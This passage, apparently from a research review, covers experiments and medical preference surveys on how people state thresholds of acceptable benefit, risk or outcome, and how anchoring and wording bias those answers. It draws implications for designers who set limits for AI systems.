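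In an investment game from the same period, participants stated two thresholds, one for subsistence and one for success. The first resembles the least a person would tolerate, and the second the level that would satisfy them. Participants divided their money between riskless bonds and risky assets, which let the experimenters distinguish people who could have met both thresholds from people who did.

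Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, also asked for two aspirations, one for a good market and one for a bad one. Their 298 students each did 18 investment tasks twice. The prize was either €14 or €4, and the investment determined the chance of getting the larger one. That chance was

(e − i)(c + i) in a good market, up to a maximum of 100%, and

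(e − i)c in a bad market,

where e is the money available, i is the amount put into a risky asset, and c is the repayment rate of a safe bond. With e = 3 and c = 0.29, a student who risks 0.05 is certain of the larger prize in a good market and has an 86% chance in a bad one. Risking a whole unit adds nothing in the good market and cuts the chance in the bad market to 58%.

About half the students simply invested. The others first stated the chance of winning the larger prize that they aspired to in each market, then tried out investments with a slider, and could revise their aspirations once. If an investment fell short of the aspiration for the market that occurred, the student had no chance of winning that prize.

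About 80% of the final choices met both aspirations. When one failed, it was nearly always the aspiration for the bad market. The students also asked for far too little. Even when their investment made the larger prize certain in a good market, they had aspired on average to only about a 70% chance of it, and that was the chance they got. Some caution made sense, because they lost the whole chance if they asked for slightly too much, but only the difference if they asked for too little. They also had to judge the chances from the height of a column on the screen, which can explain some errors, although a full column is hard to misread.

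Students who stated aspirations also invested worse. Compared with the best possible choice, they gave up 14 to 15 percentage points of their overall chance of the larger prize, while students who only invested gave up 7 to 8. Di Cagno and colleagues suspect that forming aspirations crowds out thinking about the decision. This matters less to a designer, because the AI system would do the investing. The low aspirations are a more serious problem, because a bounded objective gives the system no reason to deliver more than the person asked for.

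### What people change when they fall short

Somebody who learns that a plan won't reach their target can change the plan, the target or their beliefs about the world. Berninghaus and colleagues tested which of the three people change. They had 128 students act as sellers in a market with two firms, with a new opponent each time. The price was D minus the total quantity the two firms sold, and D was equally likely to be 12, 24 or 48. For each value of D, a student chose a quantity, predicted the other firm's quantity, and stated an aspiration, meaning a profit that would be satisfactory. A random draw decided whether the student's pay depended on the accuracy of the prediction or on the aspirations. If it depended on the aspirations, a student whose profit fell short of their aspiration received the highest of their three aspirations that the profit did cover.

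When D = 24, a student who sells 5 units and expects the other firm to sell 8 can expect a price of 11 and a profit of 55. If she aspires to 60, her plan fails, but she only needs to sell one more unit to expect a price of 10 and a profit of 60.

In the first 12 periods, the students could not continue until their plans met their aspirations. Their first attempt did so in 77% of cases. In the rest, 66% of the changes were to the aspiration, and about 17% each were to the quantity and the prediction. The students had no new information about the other firm, so it was reasonable to leave their predictions alone, but they could have looked for a better quantity. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest, while cautioning that they are explaining the result after the fact, that choosing a new quantity requires thinking through the market again, whereas lowering the target requires no calculation.

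"This plan doesn't meet your threshold" and "no plan meets your threshold" mean very different things, but people may well respond to both by lowering the threshold. If the system has not searched thoroughly, its user could then accept a worse outcome than necessary. It would be safer for the system to ask for a new threshold only after establishing that the old one is infeasible, and to tell the user how it established this.

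In the last 12 periods, students could ignore the check, but more than 60% in each period still ended with a plan that met all their aspirations. Over those periods, 37% of the students managed it every time and 11% never did. This is weaker evidence that people act on the thresholds they state than it may seem, because students made revisions after only 150 of 1,368 failed checks, and most of those who passed had set aspirations that were easy to meet. Over both phases, about 70% of the participants who met their aspirations had asked for less than their own plan would yield in all three cases.

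A low threshold is easy to meet by accident. If a student aspires to 40 and expects 55, her choice fits the threshold, but she might have chosen the same quantity without one. Agreement between thresholds and choices is therefore much more convincing when the threshold is high enough to rule out some choices.

Participants may have set modest aspirations partly because the payment rule rewarded playing safe. Berninghaus and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the modesty. In a related experiment with three sellers, participants could state a separate aspiration for each thing the others might do, which removed most of the reason to play safe. About 77% still set at least one aspiration below what they could have had.

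### Thresholds that follow the surroundings

Researchers can also infer a person's threshold without asking for it, by observing when the person stops searching. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) gave students lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money and let them keep the amount they chose. The choice was difficult because each amount was written out in words as a calculation with either three or seven additions and subtractions. In the plain version of the task, students failed to choose the largest amount 38% of the time.

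In the main version, 76 students could switch their selection at any moment. The computer picked a random time within two minutes and paid out whatever each student had selected then, so they had good reason to keep their current favourite selected. Each switch showed that the student was still searching and that the previous selection had not been good enough to make them stop.

Most participants behaved as Simon had described. They moved from worse amounts to better ones and stopped once they found one above a certain level. For the short sums, Caplin and colleagues estimated this level at $9.54 in lists of 10, $11.18 in lists of 20 and $15.54 in lists of 40. For the long sums, it ranged from $6.36 to $10.84. A fixed stopping level accounted for about 86% of the decisions to stop or go on with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

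It makes sense for people to settle for less when the sums are harder. The effect of the list's length is more puzzling. In the plain version, a person who searches optimally should stop at the level u for which

average of max(z − u, 0) = cost of checking one more option,

where z is the value of the next option. The left side is what one more look can be expected to add. The length of the list does not appear in the formula, yet the estimated level for short sums in the plain version rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. Given how the prizes were distributed, both levels can be optimal only if checking a sum costs a student about 32 cents in the short list and about 6 cents in the long one. The sums were equally hard in both.

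Caplin and colleagues conclude that people probably use a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings. This result makes past choices an unreliable source of thresholds for designers. A system that observed its owner shopping in a small store would infer a lower standard than if it had observed her in a large one. The estimates also assume that all students facing the same kind of list had the same threshold, apart from random variation, so they reveal little about any individual.

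Prices can have a similar effect. In *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, van Baal (2026) tracked the highest price that 428 people aged 15 to 79 would pay for a product as they went from one simulated seller to the next. Van Baal asked for that price and then drew another at random. Anyone whose stated price was at least as high as the random one would buy at the random price. Overstating therefore risked a bad purchase, and understating risked missing a good one. People answered before they visited the first seller and again after every seller from whom they didn't buy.

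The answers moved towards the lowest price seen so far. If every seller was expensive, people became willing to pay more. The product was only a letter of the alphabet with a fixed resale value, so it had no qualities they could have come to appreciate. But some of the movement may still have been sensible. Shoppers who don't know the usual price learn from each quote what they are likely to find elsewhere, and they should be less choosy if they learn that bargains are rare. The experiment shows which way the threshold moves, but it is harder to say how much of the movement is a mistake.

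A stated range of payoffs can be enough for people to set a threshold. In *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017), 48 participants faced 100 problems, each with a few hidden payoffs between 1 and 100. They could take the lowest payoff for free or pay a fee to get the highest. They could also name an aspiration level and pay a smaller fee to learn whether any payoff reached it. With payoffs of 9, 18, 19, 55 and 75, someone who named 40 would learn that at least one payoff reached it, and could then stop and take the 55, minus the fee.

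The experiment tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people want to limit how much they could regret. The best aspiration level under this theory is halfway between the lowest and highest values that are still possible. Participants came close to this, on average giving a weight of 0.44 to the lower limit and 0.55 to the upper one, plus a small constant. They were much worse at deciding whether to set an aspiration at all. Their choice among the three options matched the theory 56% of the time, and they took the free payoff in half the problems, though it was the best choice under the theory in 17.5%. In 39 cases they aspired to more than 100, which they knew was impossible.

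The midpoint is a sensible place to start when you know nothing except the range, so whoever states the range largely determines the answer. If a designer asks how many litres of water a garden robot may use and mentions that the tap can deliver 100, an answer near 50 may have little to do with how much water the tomatoes need.

### Stating a threshold and acting on it

A threshold for an AI system has to cover situations its owner has not yet faced. *When to Stop* (Angelovski and Güth, 2017) compared thresholds of this kind with actual decisions. Participants saw up to 15 candidates one at a time, each equally likely to have any value from 24 to 123. They earned the value of the candidate they accepted, could not go back to one they had rejected, and had to accept the last if they reached it.

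The best threshold in this task falls as candidates run out. With two still to come, it is 86. With one still to come, the current candidate is worth taking at 74 or more, because the last one is worth 73.5 on average.

Some participants wrote down a threshold for every stage before the search began. Others stated each threshold as they reached that stage, and a third group accepted or rejected without stating any. Among those who planned ahead, 27% of those who started with short searches raised their threshold at a later stage, as did 43% of those who started with long ones. Among people who stated thresholds one at a time, 6% did. Part of this gap arises because their searches often ended early, which left fewer thresholds to compare. When Angelovski and Güth shortened the plans of those who started with short searches to match, the 27% fell to 14.5%, and the remaining gap could be chance.

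Some of the planners raised their threshold only at the end, when one or two candidates were left. Angelovski and Güth compare this to gamblers who take bigger risks after losing. These planners seem to have imagined a long, fruitless search and decided that it should at least end in success. Someone who sets a fallback threshold for an AI system might make the same mistake by imagining how disappointed they would be instead of considering what would still be possible.

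The participants who only accepted or rejected candidates also stopped sooner. When there were 15 candidates, they saw 4.1 on average, compared with about 5 for people who stated thresholds one at a time and for the planners who had started with short searches. Angelovski and Güth had expected this, reasoning that a good candidate on the screen is more tempting than an imagined one. If that is the reason, people in practice accept options that fall short of their stated thresholds.

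However, the order of the tasks may matter as much as the difference between stating a threshold and acting. The planners who started with 15 candidates saw only 3.9 of them, even though they had stated all their thresholds in advance. The people who simply accepted or rejected candidates had also started with 15, while the two groups that searched longer had practised on 5 and 10 first. The effect on outcomes was also small. With 15 candidates, the average value people obtained was between about 102 and 110 in every group.

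The easiest lesson for designers to apply is to ask for thresholds one stage at a time where the task allows it. If a system needs all the thresholds in advance, it can at least check them for reversals and ask the person about any it finds.

### Small stakes and one's own money

The sums in these experiments were modest. Hey and colleagues paid an average of £13.05, and Caplin and colleagues paid about $32 in the plain version of their task. Van Baal paid €3 for taking part and raffled 15 vouchers worth €20 each. Most participants were students, although van Baal recruited more widely. When more depends on a threshold, people may think harder about it or, just as possibly, fear may make them set it at a level nothing can meet, but experiments with payments this small cannot show whether either happens.

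The thresholds also concerned only the participant's own winnings. Di Cagno and colleagues chose an investment task partly to discourage people from thinking about anyone else. The experiment is clean because the researchers know what every outcome is worth to the participant and can tell when a threshold is too low. They can also see whether people act on their thresholds. But someone who must name an acceptable chance that a delivery robot will knock over a stranger is not deciding about their own money, and no experimenter can calculate the right answer for them.

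## Surveys that ask how much benefit or risk is enough

Medical researchers have the most developed methods for asking people how much benefit or risk is enough. They ask patients directly because nobody can calculate for a patient how much pain relief makes an operation worth having, or how great a risk of bleeding is too great. Hauber and Coulter (2019), in *Using the threshold technique to elicit patient preferences*, reviewed 43 studies that used one of these methods. Most estimated the smallest benefit that would make a treatment worthwhile, and over half estimated the greatest risk that patients would accept in return for a benefit. Hauber and Coulter note that the US Food and Drug Administration used evidence from such a study when it decided to allow wider use of dialysis at home.

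### Changing one feature at a time

The threshold technique starts with a choice between two options. One is usually the treatment a patient would get anyway, and the other offers some extra benefit but also some extra burden. The researcher varies one numerical feature of the new option and keeps everything else fixed. If the respondent chooses the new option, the researcher makes that feature worse and asks again; if not, the researcher makes it better. The questions stop when the respondent switches.

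In an example from the review, Devereaux and colleagues questioned patients and physicians about drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. They told respondents that without a drug, 12% of people would have a stroke within two years and 3% would have a severe bleed. They found the smallest benefit each respondent would accept by offering warfarin with a 5% risk of bleeding and raising the risk of stroke from zero until the respondent preferred no drug. They found the greatest harm each would accept by holding the risk of stroke on warfarin at 4% and varying the risk of bleeding, starting at 25%. Physicians tolerated less bleeding than patients did, so a system that followed the physicians' limits would have withheld the drug from some patients who thought it worth taking.

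Corazolla, Eskes and colleagues (2024), in *Different diseases, different needs*, used the technique to ask people with rare inherited diseases about gene therapy. They varied one risk at a time, with three choices for each. The following example uses made-up levels to show how one respondent might move through the choices about severe side effects, meaning ones that lead to a hospital stay.

1. Gene therapy has a 20% chance of severe side effects. She keeps her current treatment.
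2. The chance falls to 5%. She chooses gene therapy.
3. The chance rises to 10%. She keeps her current treatment.

Her answers show that the highest chance she would accept is at least 5% and less than 10%. A designer should use 5%, because she never agreed to anything higher. Researchers who need a single number sometimes take the midpoint, 7.5%, but if people's limits were spread evenly over the interval, half of the people who gave the same answers would reject 7.5%. For a minimum benefit, the cautious choice is the upper end of the interval. More questions would narrow the interval but make the survey longer, and they would not remove any influence of the first number on later answers.

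### Gene therapy for three diseases

Corazolla and colleagues received 85 surveys. Fifteen came from people with Gaucher disease, whose current treatment gives them a nearly normal life expectancy. Another 62 came from people with Fabry disease, which affects the heart, kidneys and nerves. Its treatments work better for some people than others, and men are on average more severely ill than women. The other eight came from parents of people with severe mucopolysaccharidosis type III, which damages mental development from an early age and has no approved treatment.

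Tolerance tended to rise with the severity of the disease, though the trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers varied the chance of mild side effects, 13% of the Gaucher patients chose gene therapy every time, compared with 39% of the women with Fabry disease, 71% of the men with it and 75% of the parents (six of eight). The trend makes sense because the Gaucher patients were taking on new risks for little more than the convenience of a single treatment, while the parents had no treatment to give up. For this question, the researchers had told the Gaucher and Fabry patients to assume that gene therapy and their current treatment were equally effective.

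People also distinguished between the risks. For severe side effects, only 16% of the women with Fabry disease, 44% of the men and 38% of the parents chose gene therapy every time. This is a modest sign of consistency, since anyone who accepts a given chance of a hospital stay should accept the same chance of something milder.

But the technique found few limits in the middle of the scale. Half of the women with Fabry disease kept their current treatment whatever the chance of mild side effects, and only 11% switched at some point in the range. A limit halfway between those who always kept their treatment and those who always chose the alternative would suit few of the women.

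Corazolla and colleagues asked the people at either end to name their own limit. Some Gaucher patients would not accept any risk of mild side effects, while most of the parents who always chose gene therapy would accept a 100% chance. A designer can represent an answer of 100% by leaving out the limit. An answer of 0% is harder to interpret, because the person may want gene therapy only if it never causes mild side effects, or may not want it at all.

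### How much relief is worth an operation

The benefit-harm trade-off method is nearly the same, but it keeps the harms fixed and varies only the benefit. It measures the smallest worthwhile effect, which is the least benefit at which a person finds a treatment worth its costs, risks and trouble.

Hansford, Buchbinder and colleagues (2025) applied it to rotator cuff repair, an operation on the tendons around the shoulder, in *The smallest worthwhile effect on pain and function for rotator cuff repair*. They recruited Australians aged 45 to 75 who had been in pain for at least six months, largely through Facebook advertisements. Participants compared the repair with non-surgical treatment, such as exercise and painkillers, and separately with a smaller operation that leaves the tendons unrepaired. A participant might go through the first comparison as follows.

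1. She reads about the costs, risks and inconvenience of both treatments. She also learns that non-surgical treatment improves symptoms by 20% on average within six months.
2. The researchers ask whether the repair would be worthwhile if it led to total recovery. She agrees that it would. If she had said no, the questions would have ended there.
3. She names the improvement in pain and function that she would need on top of the 20%. Her answer is 60%.
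4. The researchers lower that figure by ten points at a time. She still accepts 50% and 40%, but not 30%.

The researchers record 40%, the last figure she accepted, although her true minimum may be anywhere between 30% and 40%. If they had stopped at step 3, they would have recorded 60%, even though she would accept less.

Fifty-six people answered at least part of the survey. The median smallest worthwhile effect was 40% in both comparisons, and the middle half of the answers ran from 20% or 30% up to about 60%. Women needed about 22 points more improvement than men in the comparison with the smaller operation, and about 15 points more in the comparison with non-surgical treatment. About a third of the participants (17 of 53 in one comparison and 17 of 51 in the other) rejected the repair even if it led to total recovery, so the medians describe only the 36 and 34 people who were willing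 to consider it.

Hansford and colleagues are already using the 40% to decide how many patients they need for a trial of the operation, which can be smaller if it only has to detect a large benefit. But the participants said how much they would each need to improve, whereas the trial will compare the average improvement in two groups. Suppose the repair completely cured half the patients and did nothing extra for the rest. Complete recovery is 80 points above the 20% improvement that everyone gets anyway, so the average extra improvement would be 40 points. That would meet the threshold even though half the patients had gained nothing from the operation.

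A smallest worthwhile effect is also the least a person would accept, like the seller's lower price in Simon's example, so it is a poor floor on its own. The figure depends on the alternative. If exercise improved symptoms by 40% instead of 20%, a repair that brought the woman in the example to 60% might no longer be worth the trouble.

### Asking again

Hansford and colleagues wrote that nobody had investigated the reliability of the benefit-harm trade-off method. They emailed participants the same questions a week later, but only 25 replied, fewer than the 53 the researchers had calculated they needed. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, for which 1 means the two sets of answers match perfectly. It was 0.76 for the comparison with the smaller operation, based on the 16 people who would still consider the repair, and 0.60 for the comparison with non-surgical treatment,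 based on 20. The plausible range for the lower figure is 0.23 to 0.82, so agreement may be anything from poor to good.

These figures leave out anyone who refused the repair the second time, so they can miss the largest changes of mind. Among the people who replied, the number who refused rose from seven to eight in one comparison and fell from seven to five in the other, so at least a few answers must have changed between a number and a refusal within a week.

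The statement that nobody had checked reliability before is true only if the benefit-harm trade-off method counts as separate from the threshold technique. Hauber and Coulter found that researchers had used the threshold technique under many names, and five of the studies they reviewed had asked the same people the questions again, with mixed results. Both methods change one feature until the respondent switches, so those results are relevant to both. No full study of the reliability of the benefit-harm trade-off method seems to have appeared since. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, which gives advice on running large trials, nevertheless calls it the most robust way to find a smallest worthwhile effect. It may well be better than the alternative offered there, a figure agreed by a panel, but one person's answer may still be unreliable.

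In *Means Can Be Deceiving*, Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) used two methods to ask 249 people how much extra risk of dying within five years they would accept for a device that made a repeat procedure on their arteries less likely. The average was 13.8% with the threshold technique and 13.0% with a choice experiment, which varies several features at once. But for about half the people, the two answers differed by more than two percentage points. A designer can therefore trust such a survey more when setting a limit for a whole population than for a particular user.

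### Accepting a drug that does nothing

Lecanemab slightly slows Alzheimer's disease. Patients need an infusion every two weeks, and they need regular brain scans because the drug can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. In Japan, a patient may pay up to 144,000 yen (about $960) a year after insurance. Tajika, Omae and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab*, explained all this to members of the Japanese public and added that without treatment, 50 people in 100 would keep their mental abilities for a year. They then asked whether respondents would choose the drug if all 100 would do so with treatment, and adjusted the number with treatment up or down according to the answers. Everyone answered once for themselves or a family member and once for someone else.

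Among the people who gave a number, the median minimum benefit was 15 extra people in 100. The researchers estimated the drug's real effect at 8. They still concluded that nearly half of respondents found the current benefit acceptable, because they counted everyone with a threshold of 10 or less. That count is too generous because the scale went up in steps of five. A person recorded at 10 had a minimum between 5 and 10, so 8 may not have been enough. The calculation also left out everyone who refused the drug outright. With them included, at most 39% would have accepted the estimated benefit for a family member.

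In a survey by Tajika and colleagues, 520 people gave the smallest benefit they would accept both for their own family and for others. Of these, 358 gave the same number for both, and the rest were split almost equally over which number was larger. The researchers had expected people to accept a smaller benefit for their own family. The result is mildly encouraging for AI, since people will often have to set limits that affect others. However, the respondents answered the two questions one after the other, and most had a relative with the disease, so many may have just repeated their first answer.

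More surprisingly, many people answered zero, meaning that they would accept the infusions, scans and costs even if the drug did nothing. In the first survey, 250 of 704 people gave this answer for at least one of the two scenarios. The researchers asked them the same questions again four months later without explaining why. Of the 204 who replied, 111 still answered zero at least once and 93 no longer did. This is the nearest thing to a test of the method's reliability over time, but it probably exaggerates how much people in general change their answers, because it covers only people who had answered zero and could only raise their answers. The retest also left fewer zeros in the final survey than there would otherwise have been, because the people who had answered zero got a second try while everyone else kept their first answer.

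The researchers asked those who stuck to zero for their reasons. Of 96 usable explanations for the family scenario, 59 mentioned hope or taking a chance, 23 mentioned fear of dementia or of becoming a burden, and 17 mentioned avoiding regret. These reasons make sense for a drug that might work, but the drug in the question helped no more people than doing nothing. An AI system that took the zero literally would accept years of useless infusions. The people who answered zero were hoping for a benefit, so zero was the wrong threshold for them, even though they gave the same answer again after four months. A designer who gets such an answer should ask what the person means before using it.

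### People who accept no level

Outright refusals are common enough that a designer has to plan for them. *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of antidepressants* (Sahker, Furukawa and colleagues) and *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of recommended psychotherapies for depression* (Sahker, Luo and colleagues, 2025) report surveys that asked people in Britain and the United States similar questions. The table shows how many people in four surveys would reject a treatment even if it always worked.

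| Treatment | People asked | Refused even a full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy for depression | 526 | 6% |
| Antidepressants | 935 | 10% |
| Lecanemab for oneself or a family member | 658 | 19% |
| Rotator cuff repair instead of non-surgical treatment | 51 | 33% |

Refusal seems to become more common as treatments become more burdensome, although the samples differ too much to be sure. Hansford and colleagues note that their participants were not seeking surgery, which may have made them more likely to rule it out.

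Researchers usually drop these people before calculating a median, which makes the result look more favourable to the treatment. The main group in the antidepressant study was people with moderate to severe symptoms who were not in treatment. Those willing to consider antidepressants wanted a median of 20 extra people in 100 to respond, compared with about 15 for existing drugs. When Sahker and colleagues included the refusers, the median rose to 25 in this group and from 25 to 30 in the full sample. They gave each refuser a threshold of 71, one more than the 70 extra responses that were possible. Any higher number would have given the same median but a different average.

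Leaving out refusers is reasonable when planning a trial that they would never join. But a system that makes arrangements for everyone might use the median to book an operation for someone who would not have it on any terms. Giving the refuser a very high threshold is not safe either, because a system that overestimates the benefit could conclude that it had met the threshold. It would be better to forbid the operation for that person, which a designer could do in the planner of Dima and colleagues by limiting its probability to zero.

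Some people can't give a threshold because the researcher varies something that doesn't affect their choice. Trafford Crump and Llewellyn-Thomas (2013), in *Characterizing the Public's Preferential Attitudes Toward End-of-Life Care Options*, interviewed Americans covered by Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. In each of four scenarios, participants chose between more and less intensive care at the end of life. The interviewers then changed how much longer the more intensive care would let them live. In every scenario, most people kept to their first choice however much the length of life changed. The researchers still judged the technique feasible, because most participants could follow the questions. But someone who wants no intensive care at the end of life has given a clear instruction, and a system that can only store a number of months can't record it.

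### After the operation

These surveys show that ordinary people can give a usable number for a choice described to them. It is much less clear whether they would stand by that number when living with the result. Hauber and Coulter say that research is still needed on whether the answers predict patients' real choices. The shoulder, gene-therapy and lecanemab studies didn't follow anyone into treatment.

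Henderson and Riddle (2022), in *The smallest worthwhile effect is superior to the MCID*, used the benefit-harm trade-off method with 121 people who were having a knee replacement, and contacted them again six months after surgery. The median patient needed a 31-point improvement in pain on a 100-point scale to find the operation worthwhile. Patients whose knees improved by at least as much as they had asked for were much more likely to be satisfied.

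This is the best evidence here that a person's stated threshold still matters to them later, but it is weaker than it looks. *Smallest Worthwhile Effect Values for Pain and Function* (Henderson, 2020), the dissertation behind the study, reports that 83 of the 121 completed the follow-up and 91% of those were satisfied, so the comparison depends on fewer than ten dissatisfied people. A patient whose knee improves a lot is also likely to pass almost any threshold and to be satisfied, so the same link could appear even if patients had picked their thresholds at random. A stronger test would check whether each patient's own threshold predicts satisfaction better than a single threshold for everybody.

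Going through the questions also changed what patients expected. Riddle and Henderson (2024) found that before the discussion, patients expected an average pain score of 87.7 six months after surgery, where a higher score means less pain. Afterwards they expected 75.0, close to what patients typically achieve. A designer who had asked them what result to aim for without this discussion would have got the higher figure, and would have set the system a target that the average patient doesn't reach.

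## Experiments that change the wording or starting point of the question

When a survey finds a threshold by changing an offer step by step, the researcher chooses the first offer. The researcher also chooses whether to describe a risk as 5 people out of 100 harmed or 95 unharmed. If people already have a threshold in mind, these choices should hardly affect the result. Experimenters test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. The groups are otherwise alike, so any difference between their average answers that is larger than chance would explain comes from the question.

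### The first offer

Health economists use the time trade-off method to measure how bad a state of health is. A respondent compares ten years in poor health with a shorter life in full health. The fewest healthy years she would accept in exchange is a threshold, and dividing it by ten gives the value of the state. Full health has a value of 1, being dead has a value of 0, and states worse than death have negative values.

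Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, had 484 Norwegians value eight states of health online. They added ten healthy years to the beginning of both lives, which let people express negative values in the same way as positive ones. One life had ten healthy years followed by ten in poor health. The other had *x* healthy years, and the value of the state was

(*x* − 10) / 10

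for the *x* at which the respondent found the two lives equally good. The researchers randomly gave each person one of 11 starting values of *x*, from 10 to 20 years, and then moved up or down according to the answers.

The estimated difference between starting at 10 and starting at 20 was 1.9 years, or 0.19 on the value scale. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a number people see first pulls their own answer toward it. The estimate leaves out 73 people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task, for example by rating the mildest state as worse than the most severe. With everyone included, the difference was 0.37. Leaving these people out may hide part of the effect, since low starting points produced more such answers. The researchers excluded 21 of the 76 people in the two groups with the lowest starting points and 4 of the 91 in the two with the highest.

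When Augestad and colleagues removed every answer that matched the first offer, which some respondents may have accepted just to finish sooner, the effect fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. The effect seems to have been concentrated at the low end. The average value was 0.08 in the lowest group, 0.27 in the middle one and 0.26 in the highest, although each group had fewer than 50 people.

The starting point had little effect on the order of the eight states or the distances between them. These answers are therefore a much better guide to which of two outcomes people consider worse than to which outcomes they consider acceptable. If a system could accept only outcomes worth at least 0.2, it would reject the average state with the lowest starting point and accept it with the middle one. The experiment cannot show which result is right, because nobody knows what these people would have answered without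 a starting point.

The content of the first offer may matter as well as its size. The standard British procedure first asks people to compare life in poor health with immediate death. In a second experiment with 765 people, replacing immediate death with five healthy years raised the values by 0.09 after exclusions and by 0.40 without them. A third of the people whose first offer was immediate death gave answers that failed the researchers' checks, compared with 9% of the others. They may have reacted more to the thought of dying immediately than to starting at zero years.

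### The same risk in different words

In *You've Been Framed*, Quaife and Chiandet (2025) asked 752 women using contraception to make eight choices, each between two products. The products differed in how well they worked, how often a woman had to use them and whether they contained hormones. Some women read that 95% of users would not become pregnant within a year, and others read that 5% would.

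Women who read the negative wording, which described pregnancies, gave about 18% more weight to effectiveness. The estimates also imply a threshold: the most effectiveness a woman would give up to avoid hormones was about 3.9 percentage points with the positive wording and 3.2 with the negative one. The survey software could not randomise, so women with an even age saw one wording and women with an odd age saw the other, a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

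Quaife and Chiandet suggest that health workers should describe the failures if they want people to understand and value effectiveness. This advice assumes that the women who gave effectiveness more weight understood it better. The experiment shows only that they answered differently, and the women who read the positive wording may have given the answers they would be happier with.

Each woman also saw some figures that covered one year and others that covered three. A product that works for 95% of women over one year works for 0.95³, or 86%, over three, if the yearly risk stays the same. Women gave 10% less weight to effectiveness when the figure covered three years. That may not be a mistake, since people often value later benefits less. Britain's guidelines for assessing treatments discount future benefits by 3.5% a year, which comes to 9.8% over three years.

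The period a threshold covers still matters. A woman who wants a product to be at least 90% effective over three years is asking for about 96.5% in each year. Shaklee and Fischhoff found in 1990 that many people did not consider that the risk of pregnancy accumulates, as Quaife and Chiandet recount. If a designer asks for an acceptable yearly risk and then runs a system for ten years, the person who answered may never have considered the total risk.

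### Prices for keyboards and noise

The best-known experiments on anchored values are in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In one, 55 business students said whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy one of the products. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Their relative valuations were consistent, but the overall level of their prices was largely arbitrary.

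The students may have been unsure of the products' quality or market price, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before they answered. They asked some of 132 participants whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and asked the rest nothing. All the participants then stated the smallest payment they would accept for listening to sounds of different lengths. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group that was asked nothing.

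In another experiment, 90 participants valued longer sounds in either increasing or decreasing order. The table shows the average payment they asked for.

| Length of sound | Shortest sound first | Longest sound first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, but they adjusted from their first answer. A designer who asks for several limits in a row may get the same pattern. If the first limit is much too high, all the others may be too, and a consistency check would not reveal the problem because the limits will still fit together.

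Letting people see each other's answers did not remove the effect of the starting number either. In an auction experiment, 53 participants in groups of six to eight bid for the chance to be paid to listen to sounds, and everyone saw all the bids. For the longest sound, people who had first considered 10 cents asked for 67 cents on average, while those who had first considered a dollar asked for $2.11. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the gap between the 10-cent and one-dollar groups did not close. Members of a group may therefore agree only because they started from the same number.

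### When the number is obviously random

Later attempts to repeat these results had mixed success. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and reported a failure to replicate. The bloggers Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that their results were entirely consistent with the original. The high number had raised answers by 29%, according to a later review, but with only 116 participants the size of the effect was very uncertain.

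*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), which includes that review, also reports a larger experiment. Each of 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest acceptable price by about two cents, with a plausible range from a 10-cent decrease to a 14-cent increase.

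Ioannidis and colleagues compared 19 studies and found no anchoring where people could clearly see that the number was random. They found a sizeable effect where the number might have been informative, and it was larger for unfamiliar goods. In one study, about a third of the participants said they had thought even a social security number was informative. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review of many kinds of judgement, found a similar pattern. On average, answers given after high and low numbers differed by 0.83 standard deviations, but the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random.

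These results are less reassuring for surveys about what an AI system may do, because such surveys meet both conditions under which the review found the largest effects. Respondents have good reason to treat the first number as a hint, since it comes from someone who presumably knows what the system can do, and most of them will never have set a limit like this before.

### A point or a range

Someone who is unsure of a threshold can answer more honestly with a range than with a single number. *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty* (Braun, Rehdanz and Schmidt, 2016) compared the two kinds of answer using spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate, a subject few people know well. Germans watched a video about the technique and chose between it and more spending on clean energy and efficiency as a way to limit warming to two degrees.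 Nearly nine in ten chose clean energy. The researchers then asked what they would pay each month to avoid the spraying.

One survey asked people for the most they would pay, and the average was €44. The other asked for an amount they would definitely pay and an amount at which they would definitely change their minds. These averaged €52 and €126, with a midpoint of €89.

People who oppose the spraying should be willing to pay more to avoid it, but the single-number answers did not follow this pattern. Their correlation with support for spraying was 0.03, and the median was €20 both for people who strongly opposed spraying and for people who somewhat supported it. The midpoints of the ranges did follow the pattern. Their correlation with support was −0.24, and the median fell from €75 among the strongest opponents to €27.50 among the strongest supporters. The cancelling of random error when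 two answers are averaged doesn't explain the stronger correlation, because the upper limit alone had a correlation of −0.26.

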